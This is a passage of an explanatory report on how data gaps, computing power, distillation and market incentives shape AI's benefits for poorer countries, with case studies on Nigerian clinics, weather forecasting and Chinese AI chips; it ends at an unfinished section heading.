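### Laboratory tests in Nigeria

Medical advice also depends on what a clinic can do and the cases it usually sees. The World Bank writes in its 2026 report that an AI tool in Nigeria tended to recommend too many laboratory tests because it followed practice in richer countries rather than local patients' needs. The bank's source is a short conference paper, *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied how much a language model's advice about tests could be improved by better instructions.

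Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study in the city of Kano. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 21 community health workers, who have three years of training, and 660 patients at two private clinics. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, a language model commented on it, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor examined the same patient separately and provided the actual care. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for three common conditions, to check who actually had them. They wrote the model's instructions partly to discourage excessive testing.

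| Condition | Patients who had it | Tested by health workers alone | Tested after AI advice | Tested by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The AI advice brought the rate of malaria testing slightly closer to the doctors' level but moved the rates of the other two tests further from it. The extra tests found almost no additional cases. For anaemia, about 24 more tests among 449 patients would have caught roughly one more case, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

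These results complicate the World Bank's account. The health workers were already ordering more than twice as many malaria tests as the doctors before they saw any AI advice, so overtesting in these clinics didn't start with the model. More testing for anaemia wasn't clearly a mistake either, since one patient in nine had it and the doctors missed nearly all of these cases, but the tests mostly went to the wrong patients.

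The pattern fits a model that learned medicine mainly from rich countries, where doctors routinely order blood and urine tests and rarely see malaria. The health workers' notes might also have left out symptoms the model needed, so the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctors had recorded. Its advice improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Incomplete notes therefore explain little of the problem, although the study can't show that training data explain the rest. The World Bank also points out that the model had no information about which diseases were common locally or at that time of year.

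The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The study took place in early 2025, and newer models may give better advice.

### How missing observations affect AI forecasts

A weather forecast has to start from an estimate of current conditions everywhere, including places with no instruments. Weather agencies produce this estimate by taking a recent forecast from a physical model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics, and correcting it with observations. For a single temperature, a simplified version of the correction is

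*a* = *f* + *K*(*o* − *f*)

where *f* is the forecast, *o* is the observation and *a* is the value that the agency records. *K* is a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the observation is more trustworthy relative to the forecast. If the forecast is 30°C, a nearby station measures 34°C and *K* is 0.75, the agency records 33°C. If there is no station and no other observation, nothing corrects the forecast and the record shows 30°C.

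Weather agencies combine past observations with a physical model's estimates to create reanalyses, which are records of past decades' weather with a value for every place and hour. Most AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis, so in regions with few observations they partly learn the physical model's errors. Researchers also often use a reanalysis to score the forecasts. If the reanalysis recorded 30°C on a day when it was really 34°C, an AI forecast of 30°C would be scored as perfect. Sparse observations can therefore make forecasts worse and hide the error from the people who test them.

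Satellites narrow the gap because they pass over poor countries as well as rich ones. But they measure radiation from above, so agencies have to infer the temperature or rainfall at ground level. Agencies check those inferences against measurements from ground stations.

### Forecast accuracy in rich and poor countries

*The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites a finding by the economists Linsenmeier and Shrader that temperature forecasts seven days ahead in high-income countries were more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in low-income countries. AI may be widening this gap. The paper also cites a comparison of two models from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one based on AI and the other on physics. The AI model was better overall, but it improved forecasts more in wealthier and more densely populated regions.

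*SAFE* (2025) seems to show the opposite. It compared how accurately several AI weather models predicted temperature and a measure of air pressure across country income groups. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, four of the models did worst in low-income countries. By 48 hours, every model had larger errors in richer countries, and the gap kept growing for forecasts further ahead.

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Many poor countries are in the tropics, where temperatures change little from day to day, so even a weak forecast can't be far wrong. A fairer measure is skill, which compares a forecast with a simple guess:

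skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the guess)

A forecast's skill is the fraction by which it reduces the error of a simple guess, usually the long-run average for that date. Suppose temperatures in a tropical city typically differ from this average by 1°C, and the forecast is off by 0.9°C. Its skill is only 0.1. In a northern city where temperatures typically differ from the average by 5°C, a forecast that is off by 2°C has a larger error, but its skill is 0.6 and it is far more useful for planning around the weather.

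This would also help explain why the pattern in *SAFE* reverses. Errors in forecasts a few hours ahead depend heavily on how well the forecaster knows current conditions, so places with few observations are at a disadvantage. Errors in forecasts several days ahead depend more on how changeable the weather is. The larger errors in rich countries are therefore weak evidence that AI forecasts serve poor countries better.

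Rain is a stronger case for AI. Forecasters in rich countries rely on ground radar to predict rain over the next few hours, and few poorer countries have much of it. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) describes Global MetNet, an AI system that can make these forecasts from satellite data without radar. The paper scores forecasts with the critical success index,

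hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

which ignores the many dry hours that any system would get right. A system that correctly predicts 50 hours of rain, misses 30 and gives 20 false alarms scores 0.5. In the Global South, Global MetNet did about as well as a leading physical model does in the Global North, and better than it for most rates of rainfall and most times ahead. It does tend to predict heavy rain too often at longer times ahead.

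For people in the Global South this is a large improvement. The paper also says that the system "effectively eliminates the gap for certain conditions", but this compares the new system in the South with an older one in the North. Northern countries can use Global MetNet too, along with their radar, so the gap between the best forecasts available in each place may still be wide. Even so, a better forecast helps a farmer decide whether to spray tomorrow. The World Bank reports that AI forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana helped farmers who had relied little on official information make better decisions about what to grow and how much to invest.

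### Small fields and missing crop labels

Satellites photograph fields in poor countries about as often as fields in rich ones, but the images come without crop labels. Developers need labels for particular fields to train a model to identify maize from space, and they need records of past yields to train one to predict harvests. French farmers declare their crops every year to claim European Union subsidies, which gives developers labels for millions of fields. Where farmers don't declare their crops, a survey team usually has to visit the fields to record what is growing.

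Small farms are also harder to see in satellite images. In the free European images that many researchers use, the smallest pixels cover 10 metres by 10. A square one-acre field, about 64 metres on each side, contains about 29 whole pixels on average, and another 25 or so straddle its edge, mixing the crop with a path or a neighbour's field. Nearly half of the pixels that touch the field are therefore mixed, compared with about 2 percent for a square field of a thousand acres. Smallholders often grow two crops together, such as cassava and millet, and when they do, even the pixels in the middle have no single correct label. Training data from large French wheat fields includes few examples of either kind of pixel.

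Advice to farmers has the same weakness, because soil and climate can vary widely even within one region. A model may recommend a sowing date or amount of fertilizer that worked in trials elsewhere, and the farmer may not find out until harvest that it was wrong for her land.

Narrower tools can need much less data. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf. The World Bank reports that Nuru did this better than agricultural extension officers, the advisers farmers would normally ask. To train such an app, developers need pictures of healthy and diseased leaves of the right crop, but not yield records, soil maps or a national crop survey.

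## Who has the computing power and researchers to build or adapt AI

Suppose an agriculture ministry photographs 50,000 cassava leaves and has its field officers label each one as healthy or diseased. Farmers benefit only once someone trains a model on the photographs, tests it on leaves from other districts and gets it onto phones. If nobody in the country can do that work, the ministry can either leave the photographs unused or give them to a foreign company, which then decides what to build and what to charge. This obstacle is more serious for some tasks than for others, because the most expensive forms of AI development cost millions of times more than the cheapest.

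### What each task requires

Two rules of thumb help estimate how much computing power a model needs. Training it takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Reading or writing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × *N* operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that. The table uses these rules and an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100.

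| Task | Example | H100 time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a large model | Meta's largest Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights, 15.6 trillion tokens) | 26 million hours | $80 million |
| Continuing to pretrain a small one | 8 billion weights, four passes through 1 billion tokens | 130 hours | $400 |
| Fine-tuning a small one | 8 billion weights, 100 million tokens | 3 hours | $10 |
| Running a small one | 8 billion weights, 1 million tokens | A few minutes | Under $1 |
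| Running a benchmark on a small one | 500 questions | A few minutes | Under $1 |

Meta reported about 31 million hours for its model, so the rule is roughly right. That was in 2024, and the leading developers now use far more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes machines that have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a government that bought just enough chips to train this year's leading model would have about a quarter of what it needed to train next year's.

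Fine-tuning is cheap enough for almost any university. Teams usually run many trials before they get a good result, but a hundred trials at $10 each would cost only $1,000. Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. Ordinary fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes for every weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100 GPU. Teams often freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which cuts the requirement to about 20 gigabytes.

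The cost of running a model depends on its size and on how many people use it. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. The largest Llama 3.1 needs about 405 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so it requires a server with eight H100 chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview*, so that server costs hundreds of thousands. A narrow service can be much cheaper. The World Bank puts the cost of Rori, a mathematics tutor that Ghanaian pupils use through WhatsApp, at $5 per student a year.

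Building a benchmark takes people's time but hardly any computing power. The test of everyday knowledge that included Ethiopia and North Korea used 500 questions and usually five local people per country. If each answer takes three minutes, that is about 125 hours of work per country, not counting the time to write the questions and check the answers. Most countries can pay for those hours, but it is harder to find someone who can design the test, notice when a translated question has no right answer, and get developers to pay attention to the results.

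A shortage of chips keeps nearly every country from building a leading model from scratch, but not from adapting or testing one.

### Where the chips are

The World Bank has compared several kinds of computing capacity across income groups.

| What the figure counts | Date | High-income countries | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the 500 top-ranked supercomputers | June 2025 | 97% | 3% |
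| Capacity of shared data centres | June 2025 | 77% | 23% |
| Secure internet servers | 2024 | 91% | 9% |
| US cloud computing exports, by destination | 2019–23 | 84% | 16% |

Low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data centre capacity and buy almost no exported cloud services. Per person, the United States has about 200 times as many secure servers as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a typical low-income one.

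None of these figures measures AI chips directly. Secure servers mostly run websites. The data centre figure covers only shared sites, which rent space to many customers, so it leaves out the huge sites that companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves. The supercomputer ranking depends on owners entering their machines, and Chinese institutions have largely stopped entering their fastest ones.

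Customs records give a more direct measure, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips and then export them. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, combines these records with data on Chinese production. It estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries, rich and poor. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Poorer countries are therefore not catching up in chips.

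A country that hosts AI chips cannot necessarily use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the whole industry into 137 possible positions and distinguish where companies are based from where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine of these positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips. A country that hosts an American company's data centre gets construction work and perhaps some tax revenue, but its universities may still have to rent computing time at the same price as everyone else.

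### Researchers and AI jobs

Research papers are spread more evenly than chips. High-income countries published 54 percent of the world's AI papers between 2000 and 2024, according to the World Bank, but they have 85 percent of AI start-ups and have received 91 percent of AI venture capital. A good paper may need only a clever idea and a few rented chips, while a start-up needs investors and a leading model needs a great deal of money and hardware.

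AI models are much more concentrated in a few countries than research papers are. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Private companies have produced 80 percent of notable models since 2022, so a strong university system no longer does much to make a country a major producer.

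High-income countries also accounted for more than 70 percent of AI-related job advertisements in 2024. But between 2021 and 2024, such advertisements rose by 16 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 11 percent in lower-middle-income countries, compared with 2 percent in high-income ones. In Kenya they rose fivefold from a very low base. The online data behind these figures cover China poorly and miss jobs filled by word of mouth, as many are in poorer countries.

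China and the United States each have 21 percent of the world's digital specialists and India has 15 percent, while all the low-income countries together have less than 1 percent. Most digital specialists maintain networks or write ordinary software, but they are the people who could most easily learn to adapt an AI model.

Training more researchers is slow because universities need people to teach them, and companies pay those people more. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of computer science graduates in the United States and Canada roughly tripled, but the number of new PhDs rose only from 1,800 to 2,100 a year. Poorer universities compete for the same small group of people. In one survey, 40 percent of African universities hadn't updated their computing courses in more than five years.

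Many of the best AI researchers also leave their home countries. The World Bank reports that 26 percent of top AI researchers come from China and 8 percent from India, and that most of them work in the United States. It treats this as a loss to their home countries, which is probably right in the short run, since researchers who work abroad aren't supervising students at home. But the figures only count where people are at one moment, so they don't show how many later return, start companies at home or work with former colleagues there, or how many studied AI because it offered a way abroad. China and India also produce many researchers, whereas a low-income country with a dozen specialists could lose most of its research capacity if four of them took jobs abroad.

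### China as a test case

China has plenty of researchers and data but relatively few advanced chips, so it offers a partial test of how much the chips matter. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute, 何 reports, so the average chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. The main reason is American export controls, which limit the chips Nvidia can sell there and the equipment and memory available to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

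*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia holds about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings can supply to computers by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips were inside. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do about 2.5 times as much as an H100.

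Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

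Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and foreign companies make most of it. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia, down from almost 4 percent in 2026. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of memory would raise that only to about 11 percent.

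Some analysts think such estimates miss much of China's capacity. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* cites an official Chinese count of AI-capable compute that far exceeds the combined capacity of the world's top supercomputers, and argues that methodology can't explain so large a gap. But methodology can explain a great deal of it. The supercomputer ranking tests calculations on 64-bit numbers, while AI capacity is usually quoted for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. An H100 is rated about 15 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. The official count also includes ordinary commercial clouds and city management systems.

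Despite this shortage, Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American systems by some months. Skilled researchers, large companies with money to spend and a big home market have evidently made up for much of the gap in chips. Abundant Chinese text on the open web doesn't explain this success, though Chinese companies hold a lot of text that crawlers can't reach. Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. But the chips' software is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

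The test is imperfect because Chinese developers use more chips than China officially imports or makes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

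Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. China's own stock was about 2 million at the end of 2025, if the smuggling estimate is right, so rented chips could add a third to it or more than quadruple it. This range is too wide to show how little compute Chinese developers work with.

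Export controls on AI chips limit China's computing power, but they have also led some customers to buy from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls, on the grounds that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei became the largest source of AI compute in China only after official Nvidia sales there paused.

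Few other countries could follow China's route. India has 15 percent of the world's digital specialists but no developer at the level of China's best. The two countries also differ in money, chips and the size of their internet companies, among other things, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. Two million H100 chips would be extremely expensive for any low-income country. China's experience does suggest that a country with enough money and skilled people can come close to the frontier with a small share of the world's chips.

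### Distillation

Some of China's progress may also have come from other companies' models. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers a large number of questions, and developers train a weaker "student" on the answers. If they have the teacher's weights, they can use its full set of probabilities and train the student to lower

−Σ *tᵢ* log *sᵢ*

where *tᵢ* is the probability the teacher gives to token *i* and *sᵢ* is the student's. This is the usual training penalty with the teacher's probabilities in place of the one correct token. It carries more information, because the student learns that "maize" was likely, "corn" almost as likely and "carburettor" hopeless. Customers of a closed chatbot normally see only the text, so they train on it as if a person had written it.

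In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well one model can be trained on another's output. It fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with DeepSeek's own reasoning model. The fine-tuned model solved 73 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error.

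Nobody objected to that experiment, since DeepSeek owned the teacher model and Alibaba had released the student model for others to adapt. The dispute is about distilling closed models. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, and said the same month that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation. A model can also learn to imitate another model's answers by accident, because many of the web pages that crawlers collect now contain chatbot answers.

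Developers in poorer countries can replace expensive handwritten examples with distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. But the student also picks up the gaps in the teacher's knowledge. If the teacher's outputs put Ethiopian New Year on 1 January instead of in September, the student will learn the wrong date.

### Getting access from abroad

Countries without AI chips can rent them by the hour from cloud companies, but poorer countries rent very little. According to the World Bank, France, Germany and the United Kingdom together import nearly as much American cloud computing as all developing countries combined, and Brazil and Mexico account for a third of what developing countries buy. Low-income countries' recorded imports are near zero, which is probably a little too low because the trade figures leave out small flows between pairs of countries.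 The figures also include ordinary storage and business software, so they only loosely measure who rents AI chips.

Open-weight models loosen the constraint further, since someone else has already paid for the pretraining. Once a team has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back. But downloading them is harder in low-income countries, where the compressed small model's 4 gigabytes is most of the data an average person uses in a year. The World Bank also warns that adapting open models takes considerable technical skill and careful data preparation, so they help most where some specialists already work.

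Governments and companies can tighten access again. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, including many uninvolved in its rivalry with China. A new administration withdrew it that May, before the caps took effect. Countries can't easily turn to China for chips instead. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had paused its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

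Companies also decide where to offer their services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and neither includes China or Russia. People in supported countries still need a way to pay. Cloud services and chatbot subscriptions usually require an international bank card, which some people can't get, and charge in dollars, so their price rises for people whose own currency falls. In 2022, several Nigerian banks cut the monthly limit on international spending with an ordinary card to $20. That would cover one standard ChatGPT subscription, or less than seven hours on an H100 at $3 an hour.

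## Why developers serve rich markets first and where the profits go

Some people in poorer countries can't pay a foreign AI company because their bank cards don't allow it. Many others can pay only a little, which gives the company less reason to improve its product for them.

### Revenue and fixed costs

Improving a language pays for itself when

*n* × *s* × (*p* − *c*) > *F*

Here *n* is the number of people who speak the language, and *s* is the share of them who become customers because of the improvement. Each customer pays *p* a year and costs *c* to serve, mostly for computing. *F* is the yearly cost of collecting data, testing the model and supporting customers in that language. This cost barely depends on the number of speakers. The same rule applies to a local use, such as advice on Kenyan tax law.

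The table applies the rule to two languages with 20 million speakers each. All the numbers are invented. In both cases the improvement costs $3 million a year and attracts 1 percent of speakers.

| | Richer market | Poorer market |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Price per year | $100 | $12 |
| Computing cost per customer | $10 | $10 |
| Left over per customer | $90 | $2 |
| Left over in total | $18 million | $400,000 |

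The price is about eight times higher in the richer market, but the money left to pay for the improvement is 45 times higher, because a chip costs the same to run for customers in either market. If the poorer market's language needed 1.5 times as many tokens, computing would cost $15 per customer there and the company would lose money on each one.

A large population can make up for low income. With 100 million speakers and computing costs of $5, the poorer market would leave $7 million a year, more than twice the fixed cost. India may be a real example. Anthropic reports that it collected better training data in ten Indian languages, all with tens of millions of speakers, and that this improved its models. According to South First (2026), India was the second-largest market for the company's chatbot by February 2026, and revenue there had doubled since October. But nearly half of the Indian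 conversations were about computing and mathematics. Many of those were probably in English, so the work on the ten languages may have added little to the revenue.

Older evidence also suggests that effort depends more on money than on the number of speakers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found that the approximate GDP of a language's speakers predicted how many research papers dealt with that language much better than the number of speakers did. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021) reports that the 100 languages researchers cover best account for 96 percent of the world's GDP but less than 60 percent of its people.

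These studies predate chatbots and can't show that expected revenue was the reason. Richer speakers also write more text, which makes their languages easier to study. Academics have their own incentives. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages didn't get more citations, so a researcher who adds Yoruba to an experiment does more work without gaining recognition for it. Some choices follow no commercial logic. Occhini and colleagues point out that Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, an invented language from *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Igbo and Somali still had no machine translation.

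### Data that many could use but nobody pays for

A bag of fertilizer can go on only one field, but any number of developers can train on the same recordings without using them up. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, use a simple model in which a firm's output is

*D*^η × *L*

where *D* is its data, *L* is its labour and η is a positive number that measures how much data matter. A firm that doubles its staff can double its output with the same data. If it also has twice as much data, its output more than doubles, which gives large firms an advantage.

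Nonrivalry also helps countries that produce little data. A model trained on American algebra textbooks can be used to teach algebra in Ghana without taking anything away from American pupils. But it is hard to get someone to pay for data that only a poorer market needs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, recording and transcribing enough Yoruba speech would cost $1 million, and the result would be worth $300,000 to each of five developers. Together the developers would gain $1.5 million, so the recordings are worth making, but a developer that paid for them alone would lose $700,000. A specialist firm could make the recordings and sell copies, but it would have to persuade at least four of the five to buy. Its price would probably also shut out a Nigerian university with $10,000 to spend, even though letting the university use the recordings would cost nothing.

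The World Bank describes several obstacles to such sales. It is often unclear who owns data, and buyers have trouble judging what a dataset is worth. Data has no standard public marketplace, so most sales are private deals tailored to a particular customer. Local data can also bring large benefits to a community while earning little for whoever collects it. Volunteers fill part of the gap by publishing free datasets, but the bank notes that they often lack the money to complete these datasets or meet a developer's particular requirements.

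Jones and Tonetti argue that firms hoard useful data because they fear a buyer will use it to build a better product and take their customers. A bank with years of small traders' payment records, for instance, might refuse to sell them to a start-up that could use them to offer cheaper loans. In the model, society does better if consumers own their data and can sell it to many firms, weighing the money against their privacy. This looks less promising for poor countries, where arranging the sale of one person's records might cost more than the records would sell for. Consumer ownership also wouldn't create text in languages that few people have written in.

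A free public dataset avoids these problems, since everyone can use it, but somebody still has to fund it. The World Bank therefore sees a role for governments. It also warns that data for some low-resource languages may not be worth the cost, particularly if business, schools and the media barely use the language and younger people are switching to another. Translation also weakens the commercial case. Some Indian systems translate the user's question into English and the answer back, which loses nuance and adds errors but costs much less than building a large dataset. A developer with a tolerable translator will invest in a language only for the extra revenue a better model would bring.

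### When the loop from users to data widens a gap

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) models the consequences of a feedback loop for a firm that uses data to make predictions, for example about what its customers will want. Better predictions improve the firm's goods, so it sells more of them, and each sale produces more data.

The benefit of each new piece of data shrinks as data accumulate. In their model, the expected squared error of a prediction is

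1/*K* + *u*

where *K* is the firm's stock of knowledge and *u* is randomness that no amount of data can remove. Each piece of data adds the same amount to *K*. Raising *K* from 1 to 2 cuts the first term from 1 to 0.5, while raising it from 10 to 11 cuts it only from 0.1 to 0.091.

For a firm with very little data, the loop can be stronger than these diminishing returns, so growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. This can trap a new firm. Its products are poor because it has little data, so it sells few of them and gains little data. It can escape by buying data or by temporarily selling at a loss, as Amazon did when it lost $2.8 billion in its early years. With other values in the model, returns diminish from the start and the trap doesn't arise. Old data also lose value as the world changes, and a larger stock loses a larger fraction of its value each period, which helps firms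 that are behind.

The model is about firms, but the same reasoning can apply to languages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the quality of a chatbot in a language is 100 × *D*/(*D* + 10), where *D* is the amount of data, and that people use it only if quality is at least 40. Each language that meets this threshold gains 10 units of data a year from its users.

| Quality | Language A, starting with 10 units | Language B, starting with 5 units | Language B, starting with 7 units |
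|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 33 | 41 |
| After 1 year | 67 | 33 | 63 |
| After 2 years | 75 | 33 | 73 |
| After 3 years | 80 | 33 | 79 |

If language B starts with 5 units of data, nobody uses the chatbot, so it never improves and the gap grows from 17 points to 47. If language B starts with 7 units, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. A government or charity could therefore have a lasting effect by paying for a small, one-off data collection, if it took the language past the threshold between these outcomes. The same collection would make little difference to a language that was already well above the threshold or would remain far below it.

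The example is unrealistic in two ways. It gives both languages the same number of users once they pass the threshold, but a language whose speakers have few smartphones would gain data more slowly. It also makes quality depend only on data in the language itself. Cross-lingual transfer can improve a Hausa chatbot without any help from Hausa-speaking users, so a better general model can get a language past the threshold. The loop is more likely to trap uses where data from elsewhere doesn't help, such as recognizing speech in a language with an unusual sound system or predicting prices in a particular town's market.

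### How much user data improve products

The evidence comes mostly from online shops and search engines. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product, so the company needs about four times as much data to halve the error. Data on other products in the same category didn't help much. Jones and Tonetti also cite a study that found little evidence that search engines become much less accurate when they keep search records for a shorter time.

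In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used a field experiment and Microsoft's search records to study why Google has so much more of the search market than Microsoft's Bing. They estimate that giving Microsoft all of Google's data on searches and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares. Habit seems to matter more. When they paid some Google users to try Bing, many formed a higher opinion of it and chose to keep it. According to a summary published by ProMarket, 40 percent of the people told to switch to Bing temporarily stayed with it for good, and 44 percent of those who stayed had forgotten to switch back.

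But Bing already has an enormous number of searches to learn from, at least in English, so with diminishing returns, we would expect more data to help it only a little. Finding this for Bing is weak evidence about a chatbot in Igbo, which might still improve a great deal with its first few million conversations.

The kind of learning also matters. In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish learning across users, where one person's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where the product adapts to each customer. If a chatbot learns a Nigerian accent from thousands of speakers, it works better for the next person with that accent. If it only remembers that one user keeps goats, that gives her a reason to stay but doesn't improve the product for anyone else. In an article for the consultancy Oxera,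 Hagiu and Wright argue that advantages from customer data are usually weaker, and less likely to lock customers in, than ordinary network effects, such as people needing to use the same messaging app as their friends.

None of this tests whether customers' conversations improve language models. AI companies train on some of them but rarely publish the effect. Chatbots also learn much of what they know from web text, paid raters and synthetic examples, so a developer can build a good one before it has any users. Data from users therefore probably explains less of the gap between languages than differences in available text and expected earnings.

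### Technology designed for other people's conditions

Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), in *Productivity Differences*, argue that poor countries would be less productive than rich ones even if they could use all the same technology. Over 90 percent of the world's research spending took place in rich countries at the time. Inventors designed for those countries because their markets were large and because poorer countries often didn't enforce patents. Rich countries have many skilled workers, so inventors created many tools for skilled workers and fewer for everyone else.

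In a simplified version of their model, a country's output is proportional to

(√(*N*ᵤ × *U*) + √(*N*ₛ × *S*))²

where *U* and *S* are the percentages of workers who are unskilled and skilled, and *N*ᵤ and *N*ₛ are the numbers of tools that inventors have designed for each group. Suppose that inventors can design 100 tools. A rich country whose workers are half skilled gets the most from 50 of each kind, and the formula gives 10,000. A poor country where only 10 percent of workers are skilled gets 8,000 from the same tools. If inventors had designed 90 tools for unskilled workers and 10 for skilled ones, it would also have reached 10,000. The poor country loses a fifth of its output because the tools suit someone else, although in this example its workers would be just as productive with the right ones.

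The theory has some support in data from 27 industries in 22 countries. Acemoglu and Zilibotti found that productivity in developing countries was 30 percent of the American level in the nine industries that used skilled labour most, and 22 percent in the nine that used it least. If poor countries simply lacked technology, they should instead be furthest behind in the most advanced industries. A standard model based on schooling and equipment predicted that an average worker in a developing country would produce 41 percent as much as an American worker. Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model predicted 28 percent, and the true figure was 21 percent. This makes their explanation plausible, but many other things missing from the standard model could also explain why its prediction was too high.

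Agriculture provides a more direct test, because scientists know which pests live where. A maize variety bred to survive insects in Iowa may have no defence against those in Kenya. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry compared the range of crop pests and diseases with data on new plant varieties, patents and harvests. They found that innovation concentrated on conditions in the leading countries, and that places with different pests adopted less of the new technology and produced less. They estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

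Acemoglu (2022) argues that AI is making the problem worse because big data help firms aim technology more precisely at a chosen market, American firms increasingly want technology that replaces workers, and some skill gaps between rich and poor countries have grown. A tool that replaces a call-centre worker is worth much less in a country where wages are a tenth of those in America.

The World Bank, however, argues that AI would suit developing countries better than earlier technologies did because it can supply expertise that is scarce there. When the engine maker Cummins set up production of a truck engine in India in the early 1960s, costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level, partly because the plant lacked technicians who could turn drawings into manufacturing specifications. AI might now do some of that work. But people still need some skill to judge AI's advice, as the study of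 health workers in Kano suggests.

### Who gets the money

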